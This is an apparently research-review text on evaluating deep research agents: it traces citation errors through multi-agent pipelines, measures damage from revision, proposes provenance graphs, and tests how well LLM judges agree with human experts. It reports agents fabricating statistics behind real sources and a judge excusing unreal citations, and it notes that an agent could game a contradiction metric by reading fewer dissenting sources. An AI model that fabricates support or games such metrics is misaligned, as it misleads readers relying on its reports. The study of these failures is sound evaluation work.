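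Omissions are just as ambiguous. If the financing section doesn't explain where the city would find the money, the agent may never have searched for funding, or it may have found a grant scheme and left it out.

### What a trace adds

One way to find the faulty component is to replace one component and keep the rest the same, as the ClaimWriter experiment did with the writer. Reading the trace usually takes less effort, because it works on reports the agent has already written.

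*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* uses traces to divide unsupported claims into two groups that can't be distinguished by checking the cited pages alone. A claim is misattributed if the cited page doesn't support it but another page the agent retrieved does, and fabricated if nothing the agent retrieved supports it.

In the January 2026 results, Gemini's and OpenAI's agents each left about 22% of their claims unsupported. Half of Gemini's unsupported claims were misattributed, compared with a third of OpenAI's. A misattributed claim needs a different link, while a fabricated one needs more research or deletion. Gemini's agent also left 19% of the users' requirements unaddressed while planning its research, compared with 4% for OpenAI's. The researchers chose tasks on which two other agents had hallucinated most, so these rates aren't typical. They also reconstructed the traces from what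 each product displayed on screen, which may leave out some steps.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, labelled errors in 2,790 runs on short-answer questions. Of the runs that succeeded, 36.9% still contained an error that had affected the path to the answer. Search steps were common but had a relatively low error rate. The rate was much higher when the agent chose between candidate answers or wrote the final one. The pattern may differ for reports, which involve more writing.

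### Tracing mistakes through several agents

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) traces citation mistakes through MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, which held the top three places on DeepResearch Bench's open-source leaderboard. In each system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the first draft.

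The method compares each agent's output with the material that agent received, and assumes for the moment that this material is correct. For each sentence, GPT-5 mini works through these checks:

1. It looks for passages in the input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the mistake is a hallucination.
2. It removes passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
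3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the agent left the output uncited.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence carries over. If these don't support the sentence, its citations are insufficient.

To trace a mistake, the system starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, and first tests whether the orchestrator handled its input correctly. If it did, the system follows the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and repeats the test. It stops when it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page.

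One sentence in an AI-Q report stated, without a citation, that Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, expected to keep most of its major holdings whatever their price relative to their intrinsic value. Someone reading only the report couldn't tell whether the agent had invented this claim. The trace shows that a researcher's note had made the same point and cited Berkshire's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the orchestrator dropped the citation when it paraphrased the note. Keeping that citation would have fixed the defect.

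In another case, the mistake began much earlier. A search tool's summary stated that a new US Space Force office would add its tracking data to shared databases, although this wasn't in any of the retrieved pages. A researcher repeated the claim in a note with links to real articles. The orchestrator summarised the note accurately, so improving the orchestrator wouldn't have prevented the error.

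The table compares how often each agent made mistakes with its share of the mistakes in the final reports. The results cover 20 English tasks from DeepResearch Bench.

| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
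| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |

AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes far more often than its orchestrator, but the method attributed far fewer of the mistakes in the reports to them. This is partly because much of what the researchers wrote never reached the final text. The method also traces each problem back only as far as the latest agent to make a mistake, so the agent shown in the last column isn't always the one that caused the problem. For example, if a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the search stops at the orchestrator and misses the invention.

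The kind of mistake also varied by agent. About 70% of the mistakes by AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. For MS-Agent's orchestrator, 99% involved citations, some of which pointed to internal notes that readers can't open. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the mistakes in the final reports were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source. Only 7.1% of TrajectoryKit's claims were supported by their own citations, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 58.7% for AI-Q. TrajectoryKit's RACE score was still competitive with MS-Agent's.

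Hirsch and colleagues suggest that weaker models hallucinate more, based on the fact that TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout while the other two use stronger models for the orchestrator. They didn't test this by swapping the models. The method also makes mistakes. Its label matched the human label for 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

### Two small changes to AI-Q

Only 3.8% of the single-document extracts that AI-Q's search tool returned contained mistakes, so they were much more reliable than the researchers' notes. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes. Separately, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. They tested each change on 50 tasks.

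| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes improved the citations, and neither noticeably affected the RACE score. The gains in recall are uncertain because the standard errors are between three and four points. Comparing the two versions task by task would be more precise.

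With the added instruction, uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's mistakes, but all citation mistakes fell only from 70% to 60%. Other citation mistakes must therefore have grown from about 22% to 47% of its mistakes. The orchestrator apparently attached a source more often, but not always a sufficient one. The researchers' share of mistakes rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. Fixing the orchestrator also exposes earlier mistakes that its own had hidden, so this rise doesn't mean that the researchers got worse.

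### Repetition from parallel drafting

Suppose one researcher writes the Norvale report's section on costs and another writes the section on financing. Both need to explain why electric buses pay for themselves, and neither can see what the other has written. A detailed plan can reduce the overlap, but some of it only becomes apparent after the researchers find their evidence.

LongCat-DeepResearch drafts its sections in parallel, which leaves each researcher more room in its context for evidence. When Meituan gave the same plan to a single researcher for the whole report, the score fell from 48.68 to 45.64 on DeepResearch Bench II and from 79.14 to 78.49 on ResearchRubrics. Parallel drafting may therefore be worth some repetition if an editor can remove it.

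A global editor checks the joined draft and gives local editors instructions for their sections. The system keeps the drafts and the instructions, so a developer can find out why any repetition remains. If the global editor gave an instruction about the repetition, the local editor failed to follow it; otherwise, the global editor missed the repetition.

Meituan also compared unedited drafts with reports revised by its original editor and by an enhanced version. The enhanced editor could read excerpts from the sources and had instructions to check facts. In the readability column, 50 means an LLM judge had no overall preference between the edited report and the draft.

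| Version | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 55.87 | 85.91 | – |
| Original editor, one round | 56.04 | 85.66 | 50.00 |
| Enhanced editor, one round | 55.15 | 85.18 | 50.42 |
| Enhanced editor, two rounds | 55.68 | 86.87 | 53.33 |
| Enhanced editor, three rounds | 58.38 | 86.00 | 53.96 |

The original editor made almost no difference. Three rounds with the enhanced editor raised the DeepResearch Bench II score by 2.5 points and left the ResearchRubrics score almost unchanged. The readability average of 53.96 on Meituan's scale combines opposite results. The judge preferred the edited reports on ResearchRubrics, where they scored 62.5, but preferred the unedited drafts on DeepResearch Bench II, where the edited reports scored 45.4.

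Individual edits had mixed effects too. In one report, the editor corrected a study's location and number of participants. In another, on universal basic income, it made the sections on pilot schemes clearer but weakened the attribution of figures, and the score fell by 1.25 points. Some score gains didn't reflect real improvements. After one edit, the judge credited several facts about hydroforming, a way of shaping metal, but most were already in the draft.

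Meituan didn't report a redundancy score, so these results don't show how much repetition the editors removed. The company acknowledges that the finished reports can still be long, dense or repetitive.

### What revision damages

Comparing a report before and after revision isolates that step, because any damage must have occurred in between. Chen and colleagues did this in January 2026 with five agents and 266 questions. They gave each agent one of three kinds of feedback on its first draft:

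- a request to add or correct one point from the question's rubric
- a request to change the format, such as adding a glossary or varying the length of sentences
- the instruction "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

A language model wrote the first two kinds of feedback to sound like comments from a user. The researchers then counted how often the agent followed the feedback, and how many of the rubric items the draft had fully or partly covered scored lower afterwards.

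| Feedback | Followed | Covered items damaged | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point of content | 90–94% | 24–39% | 31% |
| Format | 86–99% | 14–28% | 21% |
| Reflection | – | 9–21% | 13% |

The ranges are across the five agents. If a draft covers 12 items and the user asks for one more, the agent will probably add it but damage nearly four of the original 12. Some of the damage is partial, and other items may improve by chance. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the damaged items and agreed with about 96% of the judge's verdicts, so the judge's mistakes probably don't explain much of the damage.

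Requests about format shouldn't affect the content. But when a user asked for more varied sentences in a report on the software company Palantir, the agent dropped a paragraph that mentioned the company's early reliance on government contracts.

Revision also reduced the share of cited claims that were supported by their sources. The share fell by 10 to 17 percentage points for OpenAI's agent after a request about one point of content. It fell by 56 to 67 points for Perplexity's agent after the instruction to reflect, mainly because 68% of the revised reports had no citations.

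Further rounds of feedback didn't solve the problem. Perplexity's agent met 90% of requests after the first round, but after the third it met only 66% of all the requests made up to that point. It had undone some of its earlier improvements.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on a smaller set of 75 questions. One turned the feedback into a detailed editing plan, and the other had a separate model make the revision. The table shows the results for OpenAI's agent after a request about one point of content.

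| Method | Change in coverage | Covered items damaged | Change in citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revision | −3.7 | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| Editing plan | +2.2 | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| Separate reviser | +5.1 | 10.7% | −30.4 |

The separate reviser looks best on coverage and worst on citations.

The agents used 2025 models, mostly small ones, so newer agents may revise more carefully. OpenAI's larger o3 model still damaged 19.1% of covered items after requests about content, but that test had only ten questions.

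### A proposal to make every claim auditable

Most traces record what an agent did, such as its searches and the pages it opened, but not which passage led to which sentence. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that agents store these links as they work. The result would be a graph that connects each source to the reasoning that used it and then to the claims in the report. Each link would also record whether one item supports or contradicts another. The proposal includes four measures:

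| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to their sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of claim–citation pairs in which the source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of the contradictions between sources that the agent detects and reports |
| Audit effort | Average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim |

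Suppose the Norvale agent had read both the brochure and a city test that contradicts the brochure's figure for running costs. If the report mentions only that figure and not the test's, contradiction transparency is zero. Provenance soundness is close to ordinary citation precision.

No published work seems to test the four measures on real reports. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the first three with an invented example. In it, a system without a graph scores between 0 and 0.33 on each measure, and one with a graph scores a perfect 1. They don't measure how long anyone takes to check a claim. A later paper, *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026), lists the proposal among related protocols for recording evidence.

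A test would face several difficulties. To calculate contradiction transparency, evaluators would need to find every contradiction among the sources, including those the agent missed. An agent could also raise its score by reading fewer sources that disagree. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort from the number of steps and sources behind a claim, but one link to a 300-page document may take longer to check than three links to short articles. And a language model might produce a plausible path for a sentence that it wrote from memory.

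Outside evaluators may not have the records they need either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research, most of them built on language models. While 83% had released their code, only 38% had released the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run.

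## How far automatic scores agree with human readers

Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluation method, usually by comparing its results with the judgments of human experts. High agreement may mean that the method identified the better reports, but it can also occur because the reports were easy to tell apart or because the experts missed the same defects as the method.

### Measures of agreement

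The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the judge and an expert give the same verdict, such as which of two reports is better. Random guessing would agree with the expert half the time if one report must win, and a third of the time if a tie is also possible. *LitReview Arena* (2026), a test of agents that write literature reviews, gives a judge half credit when the experts had no preference, while other studies count this as a disagreement.

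Rank correlation compares two orderings. One common version, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of items. If the two orderings put $C$ pairs the same way round and $D$ pairs the opposite way round, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

This is 1 for identical orderings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

Mean absolute deviation is the average distance between the judge's score $s_i$ and the experts' score $h_i$ over $N$ reports:

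$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_i - h_i|$$

A judge that gives every report one point more than the experts do has a deviation of 1 but a perfect rank correlation. Its scores would be fine for choosing between reports but misleading for checking whether a report met a fixed standard.

### Good rankings from poor verdicts

A judge can rank systems correctly even if its choices differ from experts' on most of the close comparisons between individual reports. Suppose experts prefer agent A's report to agent B's on 60% of 200 questions. A judge also scores A's report higher on 60% of them, but its choices on individual questions are independent of the experts'. The two agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the questions, which is barely better than chance. Both will still almost certainly rank A above B overall, so a developer could use this judge to choose an agent even though a reader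 couldn't use it to choose between two reports.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five automatic judges on general AI answers. Each judge compared 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems. Their agreement with human votes was weak, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.217. Two of the judges still put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the humans did, a Kendall's tau of 0.889. But averaging over many comparisons doesn't always produce a reliable ranking. Another judge put 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order, a tau of only 0.167.

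### Five experts and six systems

Hwang and colleagues examined both levels for ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark of computer science questions whose score averages answer recall, answer relevance, citation precision and citation recall. Five experts judged reports from six systems. For each of 200 questions, they read three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes, and two experts did every one. The researchers then had medals for 600 pairs of reports to compare with the automatic score, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

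| Measure | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts | 55.0% | – |
| Agreement between experts and the score | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Rank correlation for systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rank correlation for single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The experts agreed with each other on only about half the pairs, and the score matched their judgments almost as often. Even when the experts agreed, the score differed from their shared judgment more than a third of the time.

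Ties account for much of the disagreement between experts. Hwang and colleagues write that giving half credit when only one expert declared a tie would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. But half credit could add at most 22.5 points, half of the remaining 45%, which would bring agreement to 77.5%. The published figure fits full credit, which would mean the experts chose opposite winners in only about 17% of pairs.

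The overall rankings of the six systems by score and by the experts disagree on 4 of the 15 pairs. By the formula above, this gives a tau of 0.47. The published 0.40 may be an average over the benchmark's two sets of questions. Three of the four disagreements involve Elicit, a research assistant that came second by score and fifth with the experts. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems rises to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where the experts agreed. The researchers had put all the reports in the same format, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports less appealing. Still, dropping the system that causes the most disagreement is bound to improve the result, so 0.40 is the safer figure. Also, with only six systems, a random ordering would get four or fewer of the 15 pairs wrong about 14% of the time.

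Using a stronger model as the judge made little difference. Agreement with the experts' preferences stayed between 51.5% and 57.1% with larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The choice of systems affected agreement much more. When Hwang and colleagues compared only the best and worst of three clearly different systems, the score agreed with the experts in 83.7% of cases. For the top two systems, it agreed in 43.4%. Including a few bad agents can therefore produce a high agreement rate.

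This makes agreement rates from different benchmarks hard to compare. DeepResearch Bench reports 71.3% agreement between its score and its experts, based on four systems. The experts agreed with each other only 68.4% of the time, but comparing the two figures may be unfair to the humans. Studies often compare an automatic judge with the combined verdict of several people, which is less erratic than any one person's. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that, on software engineering tasks, this often makes judges appear to match or surpass humans when the human raters disagree.

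### Asking experts about one quality at a time

An expert may award a gold medal for the clearest prose, the best coverage or the most reliable citations. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran two smaller experiments in which experts also marked each report for the qualities the benchmark measures. In the first, four experts chose questions in or near their own field (60 pairs). In the second, all five wrote questions on topics they knew very well (75 pairs).

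The table shows how often each automatic measure agreed with the experts' medals and with their marks for the same quality.

| Automatic measure | Chosen questions: medals | Chosen questions: same quality | Own questions: medals | Own questions: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
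| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

Answer recall would have seemed useless if tested only against the medals, but its agreement more than doubled when the experts marked what it was meant to measure. Huang and colleagues, who built DRBench Pro, took a similar precaution by having three experts rate breadth, depth and overall quality separately for 72 reports.

The overall score agreed with the experts' medals in 65.0% of pairs on the questions they chose and 57.3% on the questions they wrote. Hwang and colleagues infer that the judge resembles a researcher from a neighbouring field more than a specialist. Their inference is plausible, but the 7.7-point gap is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

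It's also unclear who was right when an expert and the judge disagreed. The researchers went back to 151 passages with disagreements about relevance and showed the experts the judge's reasons where these were available. The experts stood by their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Otherwise they adopted the judge's answer or called the difference subjective. A fluent explanation may have swayed some of them, and they deferred to the judge less often on questions they had written themselves.

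### Checking the same claims

In that table, agreement on citation precision was barely higher when the experts and the judge assessed the same quality, perhaps because they checked different claims. Each expert picked five to eight claims that seemed central to the report, while the judge made its own list.

In a follow-up, 15 researchers used excerpts from the cited sources to assess 80 claims that the judge had also scored. They agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support (citation recall) and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim (citation precision). Without claims from Elicit, which the researchers often found confusing, agreement rose to 75% and 81%.

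Assessing the same claims probably raised agreement, but these percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table. The table covers verdicts on pairs of reports, with three options, while the follow-up covers yes/no decisions on single claims, which are easier to match by guessing.

The direction of the judge's errors may matter more than their number. In 85% of the disagreements over full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. The judge was more lenient on about 26% of all claims, and the researcher on about 5%. By the researchers' standard, the judge would overstate citation recall by about 22 percentage points. This wouldn't affect a ranking if the judge were equally lenient with every agent, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what share of a report's claims they could rely on.

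### Giving the judge a rubric or a reference

The ScholarQA-CS2 study tested one scoring method. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges with different kinds of help. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, covers several kinds of long text and includes two collections of deep research reports:

- 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench, which three experts had scored on RACE's four dimensions
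- RealDeepResearch, a new set of 640 reports in Chinese and English with their original layout, which at least two annotators scored for logical structure, presentation and bias

The researchers tested seven models as judges, one of them in two modes, making eight set-ups. Each judge scored reports one at a time, with or without a rubric and reference material such as an expert's report. The table shows how often the scores put two reports on the same question in the same order as the human readers did, averaged over the eight set-ups.

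| What the judge received | DeepResearch Bench | RealDeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 54.8% | 41.8% |
| A rubric | 70.8% | 47.9% |
| A reference | 62.7% | 42.1% |
| Both | 70.3% | 46.6% |

A rubric helped on both sets, probably because it specified the qualities the humans had graded. Giving the judge a reference as well as the rubric brought no further gain. Longer prompts can also fail, and Chen and colleagues counted refusals and prompts over the model's limit as wrong answers.

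A judge's tie counts as wrong unless the humans also tied the two reports, so a judge can get fewer than 50% of pairs right without doing worse than a coin toss. GPT-4o-mini, with no rubric or reference, got only 35.4% of the RealDeepResearch pairs right, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the human scores.

The highest agreement with human readers on RealDeepResearch was 57.1%, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a rubric. On DeepResearch Bench it was 74.7%, from GPT-4o-mini with a rubric and a reference. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so general ability seems to be a poor guide to how well a model judges reports.

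One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered the software in detail, but had only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Another user asked about Streamable HTTP, a method for connecting AI models to outside tools, but the report mostly described a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. A reader who clearly understood what the user wanted to know could detect both mistakes without opening a source.

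### Comparing reports instead of scoring them alone

Judges do much better when they see the reports side by side. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 331 groups of two, three or four reports on the same question. Showing a judge the whole group at once improved accuracy by an average of 24.8 percentage points for pairs and 28.4 for groups of four. One version of Qwen3 identified the better report in 81.3% of pairs when it compared them, but only 52.5% when it scored them separately. Judges that scored reports separately tended to give 80 or 85 out of 100, so reports of different quality often tied.

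Most of the correct answers in this benchmark began as scores from other language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini scored the reports using methods from earlier benchmarks. Three annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them then ranked each group of reports, and the researchers discarded groups the annotators couldn't agree on. Agreement among the annotators was 63% at first and about 85% after discussion. A judge could therefore do well partly because it tends to rate reports the way the models that produced the first labels do.

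Liu and colleagues classified 52 wrong verdicts by three judges on difficult cases:

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using criteria that weren't in the rubric | 63.5% | Rewarding recent sources when the rubric emphasised an explanation |
| Lacking knowledge | 7.7% | Calling a real Chinese box-office record fabricated |
| Overlooking citation problems | 7.7% | Preferring a report with no references to one with 40 |
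| Favouring length or structure | 7.7% | Preferring a report four times as long, with diagrams and code |

In the other 13.5% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no explanation. Each 7.7% share is only four verdicts, so these figures can't show which of the rarer errors is most common.

In the citation example, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the problem but still praised the report for specific details such as a "60.82% power reduction", "even if the specific citations are not real". The length example is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues included only groups of reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10% after removing web addresses, and this pair seems to break that rule.

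Many of the errors in the largest category may be reasonable differences of opinion, because the judges hadn't seen the rubric. One question was whether to improve a small language model through trial and error or by training it to imitate a larger one. The rubric gave most weight to explaining why imitation works better, but all three judges preferred a report with newer sources and experimental results. The report the rubric favored had 21 references, but they led to only two sources, one of them a blog. A reader who wants a report to draw on more sources might well have agreed with the judges.

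### Eighty pairs and one reviewer

Wu and colleagues report much higher agreement for CompareDR, which combines checks of individual reports with pairwise comparisons. Its verdicts matched a human reviewer's on 69 of 80 pairs (86.25%). GPT-5.5 matched the reviewer on 67 pairs when it simply read both reports and chose one. The two-pair difference could easily be due to chance, so this test gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate method.

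The sample included pairs with small, medium and large gaps in their automatic scores, and the easy pairs with large gaps probably raised agreement. One member of the project team judged all 80 pairs, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. That reviewer called seven pairs a tie, and CompareDR matched none of those verdicts.

A second experiment tested the method more directly. The researchers made three versions of each of 40 reports, one better, one worse and one of equal quality, mostly by changing the analysis and presentation. Human reviewers confirmed the direction of each change. CompareDR, this time with DeepSeek as the judge, detected 32 of the 40 improvements but only 19 of the 40 degradations. RACE detected 12 improvements and 20 degradations. Both results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same revisions to choose how large a score difference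 should count as a change.

An automatic judge can agree closely with human readers on ordinary pairs of reports and still be poor at detecting damage. Two reports by different agents usually differ in many ways at once, and the judge needs to detect only some of those differences to pick the same winner as a person.

### What 61.11% means

In DeepResearch-ReportEval, Fan and colleagues compared the quality and citation scores with experts' scores, as they did for the redundancy score. After they tuned the judge's prompts on 120 reports that three experts had scored, the remaining deviation from the experts was 0.72 for quality, on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.29 for citation support, on a scale from −1 to 1.

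The quality figure is as hard to interpret as the redundancy figure. If the experts' scores were spread evenly between 2 and 4, giving every report a 3 would deviate from their scores by only 0.5 on average.

Fan and colleagues report "exact match accuracy" of 61.11% in the ranking check, which used three new reports for each of the 120 queries. This figure fits 220 out of 360, so it could count either places in the rankings or pairs of reports, since there are 360 of each. The section on repetition took it as the share of queries for which all three reports were in the right order, where chance would be one in six. That reading doesn't fit, because 61.11% of 120 is 73.3, which isn't a whole number.

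| What the researchers may have counted | Expected by chance | Share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rankings | 16.7% | 53% |
| Places in the rankings | 33.3% | 42% |
| Pairs of reports | 50.0% | 22% |

The last column works like Cohen's kappa, as a percentage. The same 61.11% could therefore be fairly good or weak. It could still measure agreement on whole rankings if some queries were dropped, since 66 of 108 is also 61.11%. Fan and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with each other, which would show how much better a judge could reasonably do.

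Because of the tuning, the deviations don't establish whether the prompts work on new reports, though editing a prompt by hand probably overfits less than training a model would. The ranking check is better evidence because it used new reports, although the queries were the same. Neither check used the reports from OpenAI, Perplexity and Gemini that the framework was later used to compare. Validation on Qwen's shorter reports could easily miss the bias against very long ones that Fan and colleagues suspect.

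A simple remedy would be to adjust the prompts on some queries and measure agreement on others, using reports from every agent in the comparison.

### Readers who don't open the sources

All of these studies treat human judgement as the standard. For citation support, that works only if the humans look at the sources.

Suppose a human reader and an automatic judge compare two versions of the Norvale report. One correctly gives the winter loss of range as 30%, and the other gives it as 5%. If neither sees the trial report, both may prefer the second version because it makes a stronger case for electric buses. They would then agree perfectly, even though the version they chose contains the false figure.

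In votes on answers from AI search systems, *Search Arena* (2025) found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on preference.

Other readers are more discerning. On *SciArena* (2025), where people vote on answers to questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations, and length influenced them less than it influenced Search Arena's users (coefficients of 0.141 and 0.33). In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges preferred fewer but more diverse citations, and penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can spot a mismatched list or repeated links to one website without opening a source,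 so these results don't show that they would notice when a cited page exists but doesn't support the claim.

Instructions can help annotators judge reports more carefully. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators had to read both reports in full, treat repeated content as a fault, and check whether citations supported the surrounding claims instead of counting the citations. But the specialists whom Huang and colleagues recruited for DeepFact still missed many planted errors, even though they knew their full pay depended on hidden tests.

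CompareDR's judge can request checks of the cited pages, and some of these found real errors. One report described a machine for removing alcohol from wine but cited a study of a different process, and the check lowered its score for evidence. Overall agreement with the human reviewer's preferences was 69 out of 80 with or without the results of these checks, so a developer who cared only about agreement would have removed the checks to save money.

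Reader preference is a defensible measure of quality because people read reports to make a decision or understand a subject, and a report with accurate citations throughout can still be useless to them. In the catalyst case, the humans saw that the report had barely addressed the question, while the judge rated its coverage highly. Readers are also best placed to judge repetition, since they have to read the same point twice. When experts disagree about which report is best, they may need different things from it. Hwang and colleagues found that some experts' preferences followed coverage and others' followed citation quality, and they argue that such differences reflect distinct ideas of quality rather than random noise.

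This reply is convincing about usefulness, but not about facts the reader hasn't checked. Someone may find the Norvale report useful because they believe its figure for winter range. To measure how much this matters, an experiment could ask readers to rank two reports, show them the results of a citation check on both, and ask them to rank the reports again. If many readers changed their rankings, their first preferences would be a poor standard for an automatic judge. If few did, citation errors may matter less to readers than evaluators assume.
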